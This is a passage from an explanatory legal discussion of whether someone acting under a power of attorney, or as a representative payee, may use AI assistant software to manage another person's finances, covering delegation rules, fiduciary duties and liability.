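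Suppose Ruth signed a durable power of attorney while she was well, and Tom now wants the assistant to handle the routine work. He can probably use it as a tool. Software that prepares payments for him to approve is closer to a calculator than to a substitute agent. Under the Act, he may delegate his authority only if the document expressly allows it, but the rule refers to delegating to a person, and software is not one. Section 203 also lets him read Ruth's messages and communicate for her electronically.

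This argument gets weaker as the software decides more. If Tom let it choose an electricity supplier, a court could reasonably find that he had handed the decision to the software's provider, which is a legal person, without Ruth's permission. A sentence in the power of attorney that allowed him to use such software and listed the decisions he must make himself would avoid much of the doubt.

Other fiduciaries have more freedom to delegate. Maine's *Use of agent by guardian or conservator* lets a guardian, or a conservator appointed by a court to manage someone's property, delegate whatever a prudent person in that position could, if they choose the agent with reasonable care. *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* examines whether trustees may delegate investment work to AI under the Uniform Prudent Investor Act. The Act does not define "agent" and focuses on how the trustee selects and supervises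 one. Lloyd Brown, a legal scholar at Swansea University, argues that AI cannot be a trustee and should have only an operational role, because discretion and judgement are central to a trustee's job. That division would suit Tom too, with the assistant matching bills to payments and drafting replies while he decides on new suppliers, unfamiliar invoices and gifts.

Tom would remain responsible for the result. When an agent engages another person, the Act protects the agent from that person's mistakes if he chose and monitored the person carefully. This protection does not fit software, so Tom would have to show that he had used the assistant with ordinary care. That would be hard if the assistant had paid $480 to a new account number without his checking. Ruth would still have to recover the money from him, but he owes her a duty that the provider may not.

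A payee who used an assistant would likewise have to answer for every payment. The Congressional Research Service notes that payees may not charge for their services unless they are guardians with a court's permission or organisations the agency has approved. If Tom were Ruth's payee and used her benefits to pay for the assistant's subscription, he would need to show that it helped her and did not merely save him work.
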